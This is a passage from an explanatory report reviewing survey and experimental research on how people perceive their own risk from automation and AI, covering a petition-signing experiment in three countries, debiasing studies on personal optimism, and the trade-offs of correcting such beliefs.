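People may want the government to act on AI without acting themselves. In October and November 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about automation and AI. They asked whether politicians should intervene, then whether respondents would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. One petition favoured the technology, another favoured protecting workers from it, and the third combined the two aims. At the end, respondents received a link to the petition they had chosen.

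Of those who had not first read a political statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign. In the whole sample, about 43% (roughly 4,900 people) said they were willing to sign, but only around 3% (roughly 340 people) did, or about one in fourteen of those who said they would.

Part of this drop may come from the survey's design. The polling company did not allow the link to appear next to the question about signing, so people had to wait until the end of the survey, when many probably wanted to leave. Signing was also public, and the researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition in each country to make people less nervous about standing out. The 3% presumably excludes these fake signatures, about 270 in total, because it would mean very little if it included them.

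Signing also doesn't measure how threatened people felt, because they could sign in favour of AI. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

Before asking about policy, the researchers showed most respondents an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about how automation and AI would affect the economy. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points compared with no statement, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced ones made them about 3 points less willing.

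Battiston and colleagues did not manipulate personal risk, since the statements were about the economy as a whole. They also asked people how likely they were to lose their own job to automation or AI within five years, and the answers did not differ significantly between the groups. So people's demand for government action changed without a clear change in how safe they felt. The researchers regard this as a sign of sociotropic concern, meaning concern for society as a whole. The result is fairly good evidence that people can want politicians to act without worrying about their own jobs. It also fits the Swiss survey, in which people's perceived personal risk from deepfakes only weakly predicted their support for regulating them.

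The experiment can't show whether people who feel safe are less likely to act on their opinions. The researchers had no way to connect the signatures on Change.org to individual answers, so they don't know whether the 3% felt more endangered than the rest. When 2,991 of the respondents answered a second survey about two months later, the statement they had read no longer affected which policies they supported.

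### Attempts to close the gap

Psychologists have tried for decades to make people feel less safe compared with others. In Weinstein's early experiments, students became less optimistic after reading about other students' circumstances. But in the four studies of health hazards in *Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions* (1995), he and William Klein tried methods such as telling people about risk factors and asking them to list things that increased their own risk, and none reduced the optimism. Having people list things that lowered their risk made them more optimistic.

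More recent experiments on COVID-19 have more easily closed the gap between how people rate their own risk and a friend's. Dolinski and colleagues closed it with an article about people following the rules. After an article about people ignoring the rules, readers still rated their own risk at 5.44 and a friend's at 6.21 on the 11-point scale. With videos of customers in a café, the gap disappeared when the customers wore no masks and crowded around the counter. A third experiment with both articles and videos produced the same contradictory results, so a health ministry applying them would have to describe compliance in articles but show violations in videos.

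Closing the gap may not have made anyone's estimates more accurate. If more people follow the rules, fewer should catch the virus, so readers of the encouraging article had reason to lower both estimates. Compared with people who had read nothing, they rated the friend's risk slightly lower but their own slightly higher. Dolinski and colleagues measured only these two ratings, not anyone's actual risk or whether readers took more precautions.

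Kulesza, Doliński and colleagues (2023), in *3–6-9 “Threatened-Me” Rule*, had people produce their own scenarios instead. In two online experiments with 1,330 participants, thinking up pessimistic scenarios about COVID-19 removed the gap, while optimistic ones left it unchanged. Weinstein and Klein found the opposite when people listed reasons for being at risk or for being safe. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine catching a new virus during a pandemic than having a heart attack decades from now. The result from Kulesza and colleagues is again about the gap, and a smaller gap does not by itself show that people judge their risk more accurately or behave differently.

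The German training experiment had almost the reverse result. It brought workers' beliefs about automation closer to the experts' figures and raised their stated willingness to train. But the researchers did not ask workers to compare their own risk with a colleague's, so workers could still have felt as much safer than their colleagues as they did before.

### What it costs to correct people

A campaign can close the self-other gap by making people's estimates of their own risk less accurate. Suppose the accountants put their own risk of losing their jobs at 10% and the average accountant's at 30%, and the correct figure for both is 10%. A campaign that has them imagine being laid off until they also put their own risk at 30% would close the gap, but it would leave them too frightened, and they would all pay $2,000 for a course that saves them $1,500 on average. Telling them that the average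 accountant's risk is 10% would also close the gap, without the wasted money or needless worry. If the correct figure is 30%, however, the frightening campaign is the better one.

Choosing between these campaigns requires a benchmark, and nobody has one for job losses to AI over the next ten years. Warnings about fake videos also do harm if they make viewers doubt real ones.

Feeling safe may also spare people distress. Dolinski and colleagues mention that Texans who thought they were less likely to catch COVID-19 also felt less stressed, depressed and helpless. This doesn't prove that feeling safe protected them, because they may have been calm for other reasons and underestimated the danger as a result. But if it did protect them, taking that feeling away would do harm unless losing it also led people to take useful precautions.

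Even people who respond to a warning may not do something that helps. Lergetporer and colleagues asked workers which occupation they would choose if they had to retrain. Workers who had learned how automatable their own occupation was did not choose occupations that were harder to automate. Those in highly automatable occupations were somewhat more likely to choose one with lower wages after learning this, though the result was borderline and the researchers had not planned the analysis. Workers had learned about the risk to their own occupation but not which occupations were safer, so some might have given up higher wages for a job that was just as easy to automate.

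Personal information did have the advantage over a general warning that it mostly worried workers in highly automatable occupations. Their concern about the future rose by 0.16 standard deviations, while other workers' concern hardly changed. Workers in the less automatable occupations even lowered their estimate of how much of their own job machines could do, by 2.4 percentage points.

Accurate information can also reduce worry. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2023) surveyed people in the United States and Germany. Most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, and about a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Showing respondents research findings on automation and jobs reduced these concerns. Lergetporer and colleagues add that learning that automation had not reduced total employment did not change what people said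 they would do in the labour market, so the reassurance apparently didn't make them careless. But Arntz and colleagues finished a first version of their paper in July 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and some of the people they reassured, such as translators, may have more reason to worry now.
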